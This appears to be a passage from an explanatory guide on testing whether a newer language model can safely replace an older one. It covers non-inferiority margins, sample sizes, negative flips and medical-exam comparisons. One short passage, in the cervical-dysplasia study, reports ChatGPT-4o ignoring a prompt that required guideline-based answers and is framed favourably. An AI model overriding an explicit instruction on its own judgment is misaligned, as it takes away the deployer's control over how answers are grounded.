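The table adds two more invented results, both with disagreement on 10% of queries. In one, a candidate ties with A on the 100 overdose questions the deployer collected separately. In the other, a candidate scores one point below A on a very large test.

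| Comparison with A | Queries | Difference | 95% interval | Significant? | Non-inferior at 3 points? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model B | 500 | +2.0 | −1.0 to +5.0 | No | Yes |
| Model C | 500 | −2.0 | −4.8 to +0.8 | No | No |
| Tie on overdose questions | 100 | 0.0 | −6.2 to +6.2 | No | No |
| Small loss, large test | 10,000 | −1.0 | −1.6 to −0.4 | Yes, worse | Yes |

The FDA guidance illustrates the last two outcomes with drugs. A tie on a small test shows very little. A candidate can be certainly worse than the incumbent and still be acceptable, provided the deployer was really willing to accept any loss smaller than the margin.

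### How many queries are enough?

C failed, but it might have failed because 500 queries were too few. Hong and colleagues give a formula for the number needed:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × V / (d + Δ)²

The 1.96 comes from the 95% interval. The 0.84 sets the power, the probability that an acceptable candidate passes, at 80%. V is the variance of the per-query scores, which is the share of queries on which the models disagree minus d². With 10% disagreement and a 3-point margin:

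- if C is truly as good as A: 7.85 × 0.10 / 0.03² = about 870 queries
- if C is truly 2 points worse: 7.85 × 0.0996 / 0.01² = about 7,800 queries

The second case needs nine times as many queries because C's true accuracy is only one point from the limit instead of three. With the deployer's 500 queries, C would pass about 56% of the time if it were equal to A, and about 11% of the time if it were 2 points worse. Failing this test is therefore weak evidence that C is unacceptable.

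Showing that B is better also takes more queries. Miller's version of the formula gives about 2,350 queries for an 80% chance of detecting a true two-point gain when the two versions disagree on 12% of queries. In Miller's example, which uses different assumptions, detecting a three-point difference takes 969 questions, and Miller suggests that new test sets should have at least 1,000.

High-stakes questions are the hardest to test adequately. A deployer may accept a loss of at most one point on overdose questions, but confirming that the candidate meets that limit would take about 7,800 such questions at the same disagreement rate, even if it is exactly as good as A. With only 100 questions, the deployer cannot rule out a five-point loss even if the two models score the same. Having pharmacists read every overdose answer would be more useful than averaging so few scores.

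### Choosing the margin first

The margin has to be based on how much errors would harm users. For the medicines assistant, a 3-point margin means accepting up to 3,000 more wrong answers a month. EMA's earlier guideline, from 2005, requires the margin to be justified on both clinical and statistical grounds and says that no single rule covers every situation. A wider margin takes fewer queries to test. With a 5-point margin, 870 queries would be enough even if C were truly 2 points worse, but the deployer would be accepting up to 5,000 more wrong answers a month.

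The deployer should write down the margin before testing, along with the other rules. Otherwise, someone who has seen C's interval of −4.8 to +0.8 can choose a 5-point margin so that C passes.

*Choosing Quantized Code LLMs by File Size and Energy per Solved Task* (Patodiya, 2026) compares 24 compressed versions of Qwen2.5-Coder, an open-weight programming model, on 542 programming tasks. It uses a 3-point margin and, unusually, discloses that Patodiya chose it "after seeing the data". The verdicts on how much compression reduces performance hold for any margin from 2.6 to 3.1 points, a narrow range.

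In the study's main comparison, a compressed 3-billion-parameter model solved 366 tasks and a more heavily compressed 7-billion-parameter model solved 363. The smaller model solved 48 tasks that the larger one failed, and failed 45 that the larger one solved (exact McNemar test, p = 0.836). The 90% interval for the smaller model's lead runs from −2.4 to +3.5 points, so it is non-inferior at a margin of 3 points. The larger model used about twice as much energy per solved task. The margin was chosen late, but this matters little here because any margin above 2.4 points gives the same result. Elsewhere, Patodiya labels leads that are not significant "unresolved" and warns that this does not establish equivalence.

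Verint rejected Gemma 3 27B, but the model would have passed a 5-point margin on both test sets, since the intervals that Casey and colleagues calculated for it went no lower than −4.8 points on either. Nova Lite would also have passed. With a 3-point margin, both models would have failed on the internal questions.

Verint instead required statistical confidence that the candidate was better than the current model. With 90% intervals, a candidate exactly as good as the current model would pass about 5% of the time on each test set. That is a strict standard for a company that had to replace its model and only needed to avoid a decline.

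However, there are good reasons not to declare Gemma acceptable after the fact. A 5-point margin chosen now has the same fault as any other margin chosen after seeing the results. Gemma would also narrowly fail that margin with 95% intervals, because its interval on the internal questions would extend to about −5.7. And Verint's method shrinks the differences between models, so a 5-point limit on its scale may allow a larger real loss.

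### Tests that make models look alike

Careless testing usually makes it harder to show that one model is better, because it makes the two models look more alike. The EMA draft warns that in a non-inferiority test, this can help a bad candidate pass.

The automatic grader in the previous section's example shrinks every difference to 60% of its true size. With that grader, a candidate that is 4 points worse than A would appear only 2.4 points worse and, with enough queries, would pass a 3-point margin. Easy questions have a similar effect. If half the test queries are so easy that both models always answer them correctly, the gap over the whole test is half the gap on the remaining queries.

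A drug trial can guard against this by including a placebo group. If the established drug doesn't beat the placebo, the trial could not have detected a bad new drug either. A deployer can likewise add a model known to be worse and check that the test ranks it below the incumbent. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) adapts an earlier method that used such known differences and also compared two samples from the same model, where any difference the test finds is noise.

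### Related queries

All the calculations so far assume that each query is a separate piece of evidence. Suppose the 500 medicines queries come from 50 drug leaflets, with ten questions on each. If B misreads a leaflet, it may get several of those ten questions wrong. The 500 queries then contain less information than 500 unrelated ones.

For groups of equal size m, the variance grows by a factor of 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where ρ is the correlation between the score differences within a group. With ten questions per leaflet and a correlation of only 0.1, the factor is 1.9. B's interval, which was −1.0 to +5.0, widens to about −2.2 to +6.2, so the deployer loses all the precision gained by pairing.

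The effect of grouping varies widely across real test sets. Miller calculated the standard errors of Anthropic models' scores with and without accounting for it. On DROP, where many questions concern the same passage, the correct standard error, which accounts for grouping, was about three times the one that ignores it. The ratio was 1.9 on MGSM, which translates the same mathematics questions into several languages, but only 1.1 on RACE-H, another reading test.

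Hong and colleagues simulated strongly related data and found that naive 95% intervals often contained the true value only 20% to 40% of the time. They also tested a model that recognises people's activities from phone sensors, using recordings from 25 people. Treating each recording as independent gave strong evidence that the model exceeded a preset benchmark (p < 0.001). Grouping the recordings by person gave p = 0.18.

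A deployer should therefore record which document, customer or conversation each query came from. One way to calculate the interval is to group queries by source, resample whole groups at random many times, and measure how much the difference varies. The disposition-drift study does this with paraphrases, keeping all versions of a question together. It also cites a 2026 finding by Messing that standard errors in typical language-model evaluations are 40% to 60% too small, which means correct intervals would be 1.7 to 2.5 times as wide.

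### Repeated runs

Some of the 60 disagreements between A and B may be due to chance. If each model has a 50% chance of answering a query correctly, they are equally good at it but will still disagree half the time. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing models statistically, makes the related point that two runs of the same model can differ by more than the published gap between two models.

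Asking each question several times and averaging the scores reduces this noise. In Miller's example, where difficulty is spread evenly from impossible to trivial, two runs cut the variance of a model's score by a third compared with one run, and four runs cut it by half. More runs can't cut it by more than two thirds, because the rest comes from the choice of questions. In another example, the smallest difference that a 198-question test can reliably detect falls from 13.2 points to 7.5 when each question is asked ten times instead of once.

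When each query is run several times, its average score counts as one observation. Treating five runs of 500 queries as 2,500 separate observations would make the confidence interval far too narrow. Repeated runs can also show which individual answers are unstable (see the next section).

Miller advises against lowering the temperature to reduce noise, even on models that allow it. If a model gets a true-or-false question right 60% of the time, it can get it right every time at a temperature of zero. This removes the variation between runs but exaggerates the differences between questions, and the test then uses a setting that users may never encounter.

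### Several candidates at once

The more models you compare, the more likely you are to find a difference that is only due to chance. Mandujano Reyes (2026), in *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation*, simulated four equally good models and tested all six pairs at the 5% level. In 19% of the simulations, at least one pair appeared to differ.

The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests. In the simulation, it reduced the false-alarm rate to 4.2%. Holm's method is slightly less strict. With 15 tests, it compares the smallest p-value with 5%/15, the next with 5%/14 and so on, stopping at the first p-value above its threshold. Mandujano Reyes also compared six real models on 1,497 MMLU-Pro questions. Five of the 15 pairs differed significantly before correction, and three still did after either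 correction.

A deployer seldom needs to compare every pair of models. Testing ten candidates against one incumbent takes ten tests, while comparing all pairs of the eleven models takes 55. Non-inferiority tests also need correcting for multiple comparisons. If ten candidates were all exactly 3 points worse than A, and their results were independent, there would be a 22% chance that at least one passed a non-inferiority test with a 3-point margin.

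Requiring one candidate to pass on several test sets has the opposite effect. A bad candidate has to be lucky more than once, so no correction is needed, but a good candidate is more likely to fail. If it has an 80% chance of passing each of two independent tests, it has only a 64% chance of passing both.

The top scorer's result also overstates its quality, even if the deployer has corrected the p-values. If five candidates were exactly as good as the incumbent, A, the highest scorer on 500 queries would typically appear to beat A by a point or more. The deployer can get a fairer estimate by testing the winner and A again on queries that weren't used to choose the winner.

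## Can a better average hide answers that got worse?

Model B answered ten more of the 500 medicines queries correctly than model A. It fixed 35 of A's mistakes but made 25 new ones (see the paired table in the previous section). Each new mistake is a negative flip, a query that the incumbent answers correctly and the candidate answers wrongly. If the test queries resemble the real ones, moving to B would turn about 5,000 right answers a month into wrong ones and about 7,000 wrong answers into right ones.

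### Measuring negative flips

The negative flip rate is the share of all test queries that go from right to wrong, so B's rate is 25 / 500 = 5%. *Positive-Congruent Training* (Yan, Xiong and colleagues, 2020) defined it this way for image classifiers. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (Sheng and Lu, 2026) divides only by the queries the old model got right, which gives 25 / 430 = 5.8%.

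The share of all judgements that got worse is easy to confuse with the share of previously correct judgements that did. *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* states that GPT-5 Mini lost 28.0% of the judgements that GPT-4o Mini had got right. But accuracy with the same prompt fell from about 58% to 37%, so the newer model must have lost more than a third of them. The 28.0% makes sense only as a share of all judgements, which would mean that GPT-5 Mini lost nearly half of those GPT-4o Mini had got right.

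Some negative flips are almost unavoidable. If A's and B's errors were independent, 86% × 12% = 10.3% of queries would be negative flips. B's rate is about half that because the two models tend to fail on the same questions. Even retraining the same model produces flips. Yan and colleagues compared two copies of an image classifier that differed only in their random starting weights. Both were 78.3% accurate, but they differed on 10.4% of the images. If those split evenly, replacing one copy with the other would give a negative flip rate of 5.2%, slightly higher than B's.

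### Why new mistakes matter

People who use an assistant every day learn where it fails. *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a doctor whose software predicts which patients will return to hospital. After a year, she knows she can trust it on elderly patients. The developer then replaces it with a version that is 98% accurate instead of 95% but makes its errors on elderly patients, and the doctor has no reason to start checking those predictions.

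Bansal and colleagues tested this with a game. Online workers had to decide whether objects were defective, with advice from an AI called Marvin. Accepting correct advice earned 4 cents, accepting wrong advice cost 16 cents, and working out the answer without Marvin earned nothing. Marvin was right 80% of the time, so workers who always accepted its advice would break even on average. They could make money only by learning where it failed, for example on blue squares.

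Halfway through the 150 rounds, Marvin's accuracy rose to 85%. Workers did better if the update introduced no new errors. If Marvin started failing on different objects, workers did worse than with the old version, because they had to relearn where it failed.

In software engineering, an update is backward compatible if programs that relied on the old version still work. *An Empirical Analysis of Backward Compatibility in Machine Learning Systems* (Srivastava, Nushi and colleagues, 2020) describes a finance department that scans receipts and checks them against a list of fake company names such as "G00gle llc." A new scanner could be more accurate overall but read those zeros as the letter o, and the forged receipts would then pass. Srivastava and colleagues recommend also measuring how many of the new model's errors the old model made too. A also got 35 of B's 60 wrong answers wrong, so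 the other 25 errors (42%) would be new to users.

Xie, Lai and colleagues (2021), in *Regression Bugs Are In Your Model!*, found negative flips, answers that change from right to wrong, across a standard set of language tasks. Echterhoff, Faghri and colleagues (2024), in *MUSCLE*, tried to remove them through training. They studied adapters, small sets of extra weights that fit a general model to one task. When they moved from Llama 1 to Llama 2 and retrained the adapter, accuracy on the multiple-choice test HellaSwag stayed at about 73%, but 10.3% of answers were negative flips.

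The remedy was another round of training, which pulled the adapted model towards the new model whenever it predicted the next token correctly and towards the old model whenever it was wrong. This cut the flip rate to 6.1% and raised accuracy to 79.5%, so part of the reduction came from making fewer mistakes of any kind. The method helped much less when the new model was far better than the old one. Between Phi 1 and Phi 1.5, it removed only about 5% of the flips on the same test. It also needs access to both models' weights, so a deployer that rents its model cannot use it.

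### Fifty runs per question

*What Aggregate Scores Miss* reports the most careful measurements of rented models. Xu and Wu compared GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol on 900 public test items: 500 graduate-level questions from SuperGPQA, 100 olympiad problems from Omni-MATH, and 300 prompts from IFBench, which tests whether a model follows exact instructions about its answer. All requests used medium reasoning effort and differed only in the model name. Each model answered every item 50 times because a single run can't show how often a model gets an item right.

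An item counts as reliably better or worse if its success rate changes by at least 20 percentage points and the change is statistically significant after a correction that limits false alarms to an expected 5% of the items flagged. An item that falls from 45 correct runs to 30 is reliably worse, but one that falls from 35 to 25 is not, because chance could explain the drop (p = 0.07). An item is practically equivalent if the 95% interval for the change lies entirely within 20 points of zero. The rest are inconclusive.

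Xu and Wu also checked whether this rule finds changes where there are none. For each item, they pooled the 100 answers from two models, randomly split them into two sets of 50, and applied the rule again. They did this 1,000 times for each comparison, and at least 95% of the shuffles produced no changed items.

| Upgrade | Test | Change in average (points) | Reliably better | Reliably worse | Equivalent | Inconclusive |
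|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5.4 to 5.5 | SuperGPQA | +2.3 | 8.2% | 5.0% | 77.0% | 9.8% |
| 5.4 to 5.5 | Omni-MATH | +7.3 | 17.0% | 6.0% | 59.0% | 18.0% |
| 5.4 to 5.5 | IFBench | +1.9 | 11.3% | 8.3% | 55.7% | 24.7% |
| 5.5 to Sol | SuperGPQA | +1.4 | 7.6% | 4.4% | 80.4% | 7.6% |
| 5.5 to Sol | Omni-MATH | −4.1 | 9.0% | 15.0% | 67.0% | 9.0% |
| 5.5 to Sol | IFBench | −3.9 | 6.7% | 13.3% | 57.0% | 23.0% |
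| 5.4 to Sol | SuperGPQA | +3.8 | 10.8% | 4.8% | 76.8% | 7.6% |
| 5.4 to Sol | Omni-MATH | +3.2 | 10.0% | 5.0% | 70.0% | 15.0% |
| 5.4 to Sol | IFBench | −2.0 | 10.7% | 13.3% | 54.3% | 21.7% |

In every comparison, some items improved and others got worse. Between 4.4% and 8.3% of items got reliably worse in the six comparisons where the average rose, and between 6.7% and 10.7% got reliably better in the three where it fell. Changing the 20-point threshold to anything from 10 to 25 points alters these shares slightly, but every comparison still has both gains and losses.

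The average can also hide a loss in one subject. From GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5, accuracy on SuperGPQA rose by 2.3 points overall but fell by 3.2 points on its 57 medicine questions. Accuracy on those questions then rose by 6.2 points with Sol. The sample is small, so the dip may not extend to other medical questions.

Most deployers would probably see fewer changes than this. Xu and Wu chose tests in which many items were neither hopeless nor trivial for these models. They rejected MMLU-Pro because only two of the 30 items they sampled met that condition. An assistant that mostly answers easy questions has fewer answers that can change. The study also covers only one provider and only public tests, so deployers can't use its percentages to forecast changes in their own assistants.

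### When only the format gets worse

IFBench's scoring software gives each answer a strict verdict and a loose one. For the strict verdict, it checks the answer exactly as written. For the loose verdict, it removes some surface formatting before applying the same checks.

| Model | Strict score | Loose score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 62.8% | 69.1% |
| GPT-5.5 | 64.6% | 69.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 60.7% | 69.7% |

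Sol scores 3.9 points below GPT-5.5 under strict scoring, but the difference is only 0.04 points under loose scoring, so almost the whole loss comes from formatting errors that loose scoring ignores. Xu and Wu classify individual items only under strict scoring, however, so the steady loose average may still hide some answers that improved and others that got worse. Sol's 4.1-point loss in mathematics came from getting more problems wrong, since none of its 5,000 answers there had a format failure, compared with 26 of GPT-5.5's.

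The effect of a format error depends on what reads the answer. A person may not notice an extra line, but a program that expects JSON, a strict text format for exchanging data, may stop working.

Chishti, Oyinloye and Li (2026), in *Test Before You Deploy*, found several such faults in a small manual test of seven Claude models, running 25 programming prompts three to five times each. Code for databases and logins stayed stable, but tasks with structured output changed more. Opus 4.5 wrapped its output in extra metadata, Sonnet 4 wrote JavaScript instead of Python, and Haiku 3.5 added explanations to answers that should have contained only code. They used Claude's web interface, where they could not hold the version or settings constant, and they don't report failure rates. Their examples are useful for deciding what to test, but they don't show how common these faults are.

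### How much is noise?

Two equally good models can disagree by chance, as the previous section explained, so some of B's 25 negative flips may be noise.

To see how far single runs can mislead, Xu and Wu drew one of the 50 runs at random for each model and item. Across the nine comparisons, this gave 175 negative flips. The full set of runs classified those items as follows:

| Result over 50 runs | Negative flips in single runs |
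|---|---|
| Reliably worse | 87 |
| Inconclusive | 54 |
| Practically equivalent | 26 |
| Reliably better | 8 |

Half of the flips were therefore real losses, and about a fifth were clearly false alarms. The single runs also missed 115 of the 202 items that had reliably got worse, so noise hid more real losses than it created false ones.

Ma, Yang and Kästner (2023), in *(Why) Is My Prompt Getting Worse?*, found that random variation only partly explains why some answers get worse after a model update. They used older GPT-3.5 models to judge whether comments were toxic. Across the updates, 10.9% of judgements went from right to wrong. In 63.8% of those cases, the model gave the same answer in all 20 repeated runs, so random variation is an unlikely cause.

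*Beyond the Mean* (Cacioli, 2026) tested small open-weight models on 2,000 MMLU-Pro questions, with ten runs of each. Llama 3.1 scored 1.6 points higher than Llama 3, and Qwen 3 scored 2.8 points higher than Qwen 2.5. The newer model did reliably better or worse on 21% of the questions for Llama and 28% for Qwen. Llama 3.1 scored lower than its predecessor in physics, as did Qwen 3 in law, but each improved in the other three subjects.

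Cacioli also compared the ten runs of the Llama models with single runs at a temperature of zero. The single runs missed 179 of 425 reliable changes, the 42% mentioned earlier. They flagged 329 questions as changed, of which 83, or 25%, had not changed reliably. That 25% is a share of the flagged questions, although Cacioli, like Xu and Wu, describes it as a share of the unchanged ones. Only about 5% of the unchanged questions were wrongly flagged.

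These figures are less reliable than Xu and Wu's. Cacioli's rule comes from clinical psychology, where researchers use it to judge whether a patient has really improved. Here it treats any change of two or more correct answers in ten runs as real. But if a model has a 50% chance of getting a question right, two sets of ten runs will differ by at least that much about half the time by chance.

A shuffle test meant to rule out chance seems to show little about whether Qwen's changes were real. Qwen's 254 losses fell within the test's limit of 299 for chance, but that limit is almost exactly what you would get by keeping all 560 changes and tossing a coin for the direction of each. The size of the changes is better evidence, because half of the changed questions moved by at least nine correct answers in ten, far more than chance would produce.

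### What a deployer can do

A rule that no answer may get worse would have blocked every upgrade that Xu and Wu tested. Because of noise, even the current model could fail it when compared with itself. The rule makes more sense for a short list of critical queries, which for the medicines assistant could be the 100 overdose questions collected earlier. Running each question 50 times on both A and B would cost about $120, plus the cost of marking. If B fails any run, a pharmacist should read the answers before the switch. Passing all 50 runs of a question doesn't rule out later failures, because a model that fails it 6% of the time has about a 5% chance of passing them all.

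For the remaining queries, Ma and colleagues recommend setting limits for groups of similar queries instead of single ones. In one of their two datasets, toxic discussions made up 42.5% of the data but 90% of the regressions, so an overall score would have understated the loss in that group. Chishti and colleagues similarly propose a separate release rule for each kind of risk. In their example of a programming assistant, more than 95% of database code must pass its tests, all JSON must be valid, and no code may break the security rules. They acknowledge that they based the thresholds in their own experiment on intuition.

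Someone should then read the negative flips and sort them by cause, because different causes need different fixes. Toloka's *GPT-5.6 got smarter. Then it kept acting* compares GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 on 711 business workflows. Where reliable success turned into reliable failure, two-thirds of the failures were unnecessary actions or wrong values written to a record. Almost none were failures to find the right information. Better search would not help much with these failures, but a check for duplicate records might.

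*The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* used Gemini 3.8 Flash, one of the models under test, to classify thousands of regressions in Gemini Flash models. Format errors caused only 4.6% of the regressions with the simpler prompt and none with the more complex one. In 18.3% of the regressions with the complex prompt, the model reasoned correctly but then gave a score that contradicted its reasoning.

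When the format is the problem, the deployer can often fix it in the parser, the code that reads the model's answer. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) recommends automatic format checks, a parser that doesn't crash on malformed output, and the provider's structured output mode if there is one. A tolerant parser can safely ignore a polite sentence before the JSON, but it should not guess a missing dose. Scoring every answer both strictly and loosely, as IFBench does, shows how many failures a better parser could remove.

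Rewriting the prompt is riskier because it can break answers that were right. Mitra and Mahmud (2026), in *Beyond Aggregate Accuracy*, had GPT-5 rewrite a prompt that GPT-4o-mini used to classify hearsay evidence. On 49 test questions, the new prompt fixed eight answers and broke nine, so the number of correct answers fell by only one even though 17 answers changed. Some of those changes may be noise, but the deployer should still rerun the whole test, including the critical queries, after every change to the prompt.

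A deployer could also keep the old model for queries the new one is likely to get wrong. Sheng and Lu tried to predict negative flips from signals such as the new model's confidence, but no signal worked best for every task and update. They then sent the riskiest 10% of queries back to the old model, which fixed some flips but also lost some of the new model's improvements. Only one of the three cases they discuss showed a clear net gain, of 1.8 points on a test of 164 programming tasks, or about three tasks. Sorting queries by topic is simpler. If the new model is worse only on overdose questions, the deployer can send those to the old model and everything else to the new one, until the provider retires the old model.

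## How much do newer models improve on specialised work?

Most comparisons of older and newer models on the same questions come from medicine, where exams supply thousands of questions with agreed answers. The newest model in the exam studies below is ChatGPT-5.2, from December 2025, and OpenAI has released several generations since. The scores are too old to guide a choice of model today, but they show how much past upgrades changed results and which tests could detect a change.

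### Medical exams

Early upgrades brought large gains. Cheverko, Mavrych and colleagues (2026), in *The performance of ChatGPT and other large language models on multiple-choice questions*, combined 207 scores from 41 studies in subjects such as anatomy and pharmacology. GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 averaged 59.3%, GPT-4 averaged 81.9%, and the models from GPT-4o to o1 averaged 90.1%. Model version accounted for about 55% of the variation in OpenAI's scores, and no other factor they tested, such as the source of the questions, accounted for more than 3%.

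Different studies used different questions, so the models were not all compared on the same ones. The tests were also small, with a median of only 31 questions. The paper describes the newest group as six times as likely as GPT-3.5 to answer correctly, but that figure is a ratio of odds. GPT-3.5 was already correct 59% of the time, so no model could be six times as likely to answer correctly. By the pooled scores, the newest group was about one and a half times as likely to be right.

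*Reasoning-optimised large language models reach near-expert accuracy on board-style orthopaedic exams* (Diniz, Yokoe and colleagues, 2025) tested GPT-4 and several later models on the same 702 questions. GPT-4 got 69.7% right and OpenAI's o3 got 93.6%. Wrong answers fell 79%, from about 213 to 45. The paper reports this as a 34% reduction in errors, but 34% is the relative increase in right answers.

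Part of that gain may come from the prompt, which required every model to return only the letter of its answer. Unlike GPT-4, o3 could still reason privately before answering. A deployer who already prompted GPT-4 to reason step by step might have gained less by switching.

Diniz and colleagues also repeated 75 of the questions immediately. On the repeat, o3 changed 5.6% of its answers (about four) and GPT-4 changed 2.8% (about two), too few to call either model more stable. The cost per 1,000 questions ranged from $0 for the open-weight Gemma 3 27B to $29.90 for Claude Opus 4 with extended reasoning.

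Three other studies include later upgrades. Almomani, Valaparla and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation of multiple generative large language models on neurology board-style questions*, tested models on 107 new questions written by neurologists. *Artificial Intelligence in Cardiology Examination* used 120 questions from a Polish specialist exam. Wang, Qin and Wu (2026), in *Performance stability despite iteration*, used the 600 written questions of China's 2024 medical licensing exam.

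| Exam | Questions | Older model | Newer model | Change in right answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Orthopaedics | 702 | GPT-4: 69.7% | o3: 93.6% | +168 |
| Neurology | 107 | ChatGPT-4: 68.2% | ChatGPT-4o: 81.3% | +14 |
| Neurology | 107 | ChatGPT-4o: 81.3% | ChatGPT-5: 84.1% | +3 |
| Cardiology | 120 | ChatGPT-4: 77.5% | ChatGPT-5: 79.2% | +2 |
| Chinese licensing | 600 | ChatGPT-4o: 87.2% | ChatGPT-5.2: 89.3% | +13 |
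| Chinese licensing | 600 | DeepSeek R1: 92.0% | DeepSeek V3.2: 91.0% | −6 |

From ChatGPT-4 to ChatGPT-5, accuracy rose by 16 points in neurology and by less than 2 in cardiology. Both tests are small, so chance could explain much of that difference. ChatGPT-5's lead over 4o in neurology was not statistically significant (p = 0.718). It answered three more questions correctly, two in neuroanatomy and one in neuromuscular disease, and its scores in the other five subjects were the same as 4o's. The neurology paper nevertheless describes "near-uniform accuracy improvements across subspecialties". Bard, an early Google chatbot that scored 54.2% overall, did best in vascular neurology, where it answered 11 of the 13 questions correctly and ChatGPT-5 answered ten.

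Neither change on the Chinese exam was significant, but the data don't establish the "stability" claimed in the study's title. The 95% interval for ChatGPT's gain, calculated from the published totals, runs from about −1.5 to +5.8 points, so the upgrade may have removed almost half of the errors or added a few. Wang and colleagues also reused the older models' scores from March 2025 and tested the new ones in February 2026, with a single run of each question through the chat websites.

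Two senior doctors classed an error as high-risk if it could directly affect a patient's safety or treatment, for example by missing an allergy. High-risk errors made up 65% of ChatGPT-4o's errors and 66% of ChatGPT-5.2's. The newer model made fewer errors overall, so its number of high-risk errors fell from 50 to 42. DeepSeek's number of high-risk errors went from 31 to 32.

### One case out of 23

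*Comparing clinical decision-making between colposcopists and large language models in cervical dysplasia* (Stalp, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) reports that ChatGPT-4o chose the correct treatment in 16 of 23 cases (69.57%) and ChatGPT-5 in 15 (65.22%). ChatGPT-5 did better on precancerous lesions (nine of 11 correct, against eight for ChatGPT-4o) and worse on cancer (three of seven, against five).

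One of the cancer cases depended on a recent trial that the German guideline did not yet cover. The prompt required answers based on the guideline. ChatGPT-4o used the trial anyway and got the case right, while ChatGPT-5 mentioned the trial, followed the guideline and got it wrong. If the answer key had followed the guideline on that case, ChatGPT-5 would have led by 16 to 15.

Stalp and colleagues ran no significance test and describe their results as exploratory, but the case is still worth remembering when a new model scores four points below its predecessor.

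### When a test runs out of room

A test is saturated when models get nearly everything right and it can no longer separate them. *Swedish Medical LLM Benchmark* (Moëll, Farestam and Beskow, 2025) tested 18 models on up to 2,665 questions in four parts. Several models scored around 95% on the emergency and general medicine parts, and o3 reached 97% in general medicine. Going from 95% to 97% removes two fifths of the errors, which could matter a great deal to patients. But on 666 questions that is a difference of only 13 answers, which a few mistakes in the answer key could hide.

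Newer models look worse on another part of the same benchmark, which consists of 1,000 research questions, translated from English, to be answered "yes", "no" or "maybe". Most of the correct answers are "yes", and newer models answered "yes" less often. GPT-4 Turbo scored 53.9%, and the later GPT-4.1 scored 36.8%.

Moëll and colleagues call the translated questions the least reliable part, yet they supply 38% of the overall score, which is why GPT-4 Turbo comes first overall with 75.6%, ahead of GPT-4.1 with 71.3%. Without those questions, GPT-4.1 would lead by 92.0% to 88.6%. Claude 3.7 likewise scored 4.8 points below the October version of Claude 3.5 overall, but would be slightly ahead without them. An apparent decline like this is a good reason to look at the questions before rejecting the model.

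### Questions the model may have seen

Exam questions often circulate online, so a model may have been trained on them, a problem called contamination. Giving both models the same questions doesn't remove it, because the newer model has usually been trained on more recent data, which is more likely to include them. Diniz and colleagues took their questions from the free section of a public revision website and acknowledge that some may have been in the training data.

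New questions are the best protection against memorised answers, and Almomani and colleagues wrote theirs from scratch. A later edition of an exam can also serve as a check. ChatGPT-5.2's training data extends to August 2025, a year after the 2024 Chinese exam, so it could include those questions. The model got 536 of 600 questions right on both that exam and the August 2025 one, even though the later exam had more hard questions, so memorised answers probably did little to raise its 2024 score. Wang and colleagues couldn't repeat the check on the older DeepSeek model because DeepSeek's website no longer offered it.

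Models can score higher on finance questions about real companies than on those about invented ones, even if they haven't seen the questions before. *Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines* (Patel, Hosanagar and colleagues, 2026) used 615 open-ended questions from business-school cases, some about real firms and some about invented ones. On the finance questions, three recent models averaged 85.9% for real firms and 70.9% for invented ones. Patel and colleagues suspect that the models were trained on public filings and press coverage of the real firms. Most other subjects showed no such advantage. An assistant that analyses private companies' accounts will probably score closer to the lower figure.

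### From exam questions to ordinary work

An exam question normally contains every fact needed to answer it, and a multiple-choice question also lists the right answer. But someone using the medicines assistant may leave out the dose, misspell the drug or ask two things at once. Professional tasks can also require several steps in the right order, and one mistake can spoil the result.

*PhysicianBench* (2026) tests models on clinical tasks in electronic health-record systems. GPT-5.5 completed 46.3% of the tasks at the first attempt but succeeded in all three runs on only 28.0%, far below the 90% that much older models reach on exams. Claude Opus 4.6 and its successor, Opus 4.7, each succeeded in all three runs on 18.0% of the tasks, so that upgrade did not improve consistency.

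On *BC-Bench* (2026), which tests bug fixing in business-management software, moving from Claude Opus 4.5 to 4.6 raised the average success rate by 5.3 percentage points and the share of bugs fixed in all five runs by 11.9. The gain was therefore larger for users who depend on getting the same result every time.

Patel and colleagues' business questions allow a longer comparison on open-ended work. Another language model marked each answer against a checklist taken from the instructor's solution. The partial-credit score is the share of the checklist that an answer covers, and an answer is complete if it covers every item.

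| Model | Partial credit | Complete answers |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 63.9% | 13.2% |
| GPT-5 | 84.9% | 46.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 87.2% | 47.6% |

GPT-4.1, released between the first two, scored 80.7% for partial credit, so most of the two-year gain had been made by then. Patel and colleagues expect progress to slow as scores approach the ceiling. That might explain the partial-credit scores, but fewer than half of the answers were complete, and that share rose by only 1.1 points from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4. Something other than saturation must have slowed progress on this test. The checklist also doesn't penalise false statements about anything it doesn't cover, so a model that writes more could gain points without becoming more accurate.

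Models can still have room to improve on multiple-choice tests of professional knowledge. *ORQA* (2026) draws on sources such as licensing bodies and workplace-safety agencies, and gives six options per question, so guessing would score about 17%. Scores rose from 33.3% for GPT-3.5 Turbo to 60.3% for GPT-5.4.

Newer models still do worse on legal cases governed by an old version of a statute than on those governed by the new one, a weakness that an overall score could easily hide. *When Do LLMs Apply the Wrong Law?* (2026) tests whether a model applies the version that governs the case. All nine configurations in its main test scored above 70% on new-law cases and below 25% on old-law cases. A gap remained in the later GPT-5.6 and Claude 5.5 families. More reasoning did not reliably help. GPT-5.6 Sol got 40.6% of the old-law cases right at low effort and 32.9% at maximum effort. An assistant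 that answers questions about old contracts or past tax years needs a separate test set of old-law cases.

The amount of text a model is allowed to process, its token budget, also affects how large an upgrade looks. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, tested three generations each of Claude Opus and GPT-5 on mathematics, programming, expert knowledge and HealthBench Hard, a set of medical conversations marked against doctors' criteria. Newer models usually scored higher when given large budgets, so a test with a small budget can understate their progress. McFadyen and colleagues recommend comparing generations at matched budgets over a wide range.

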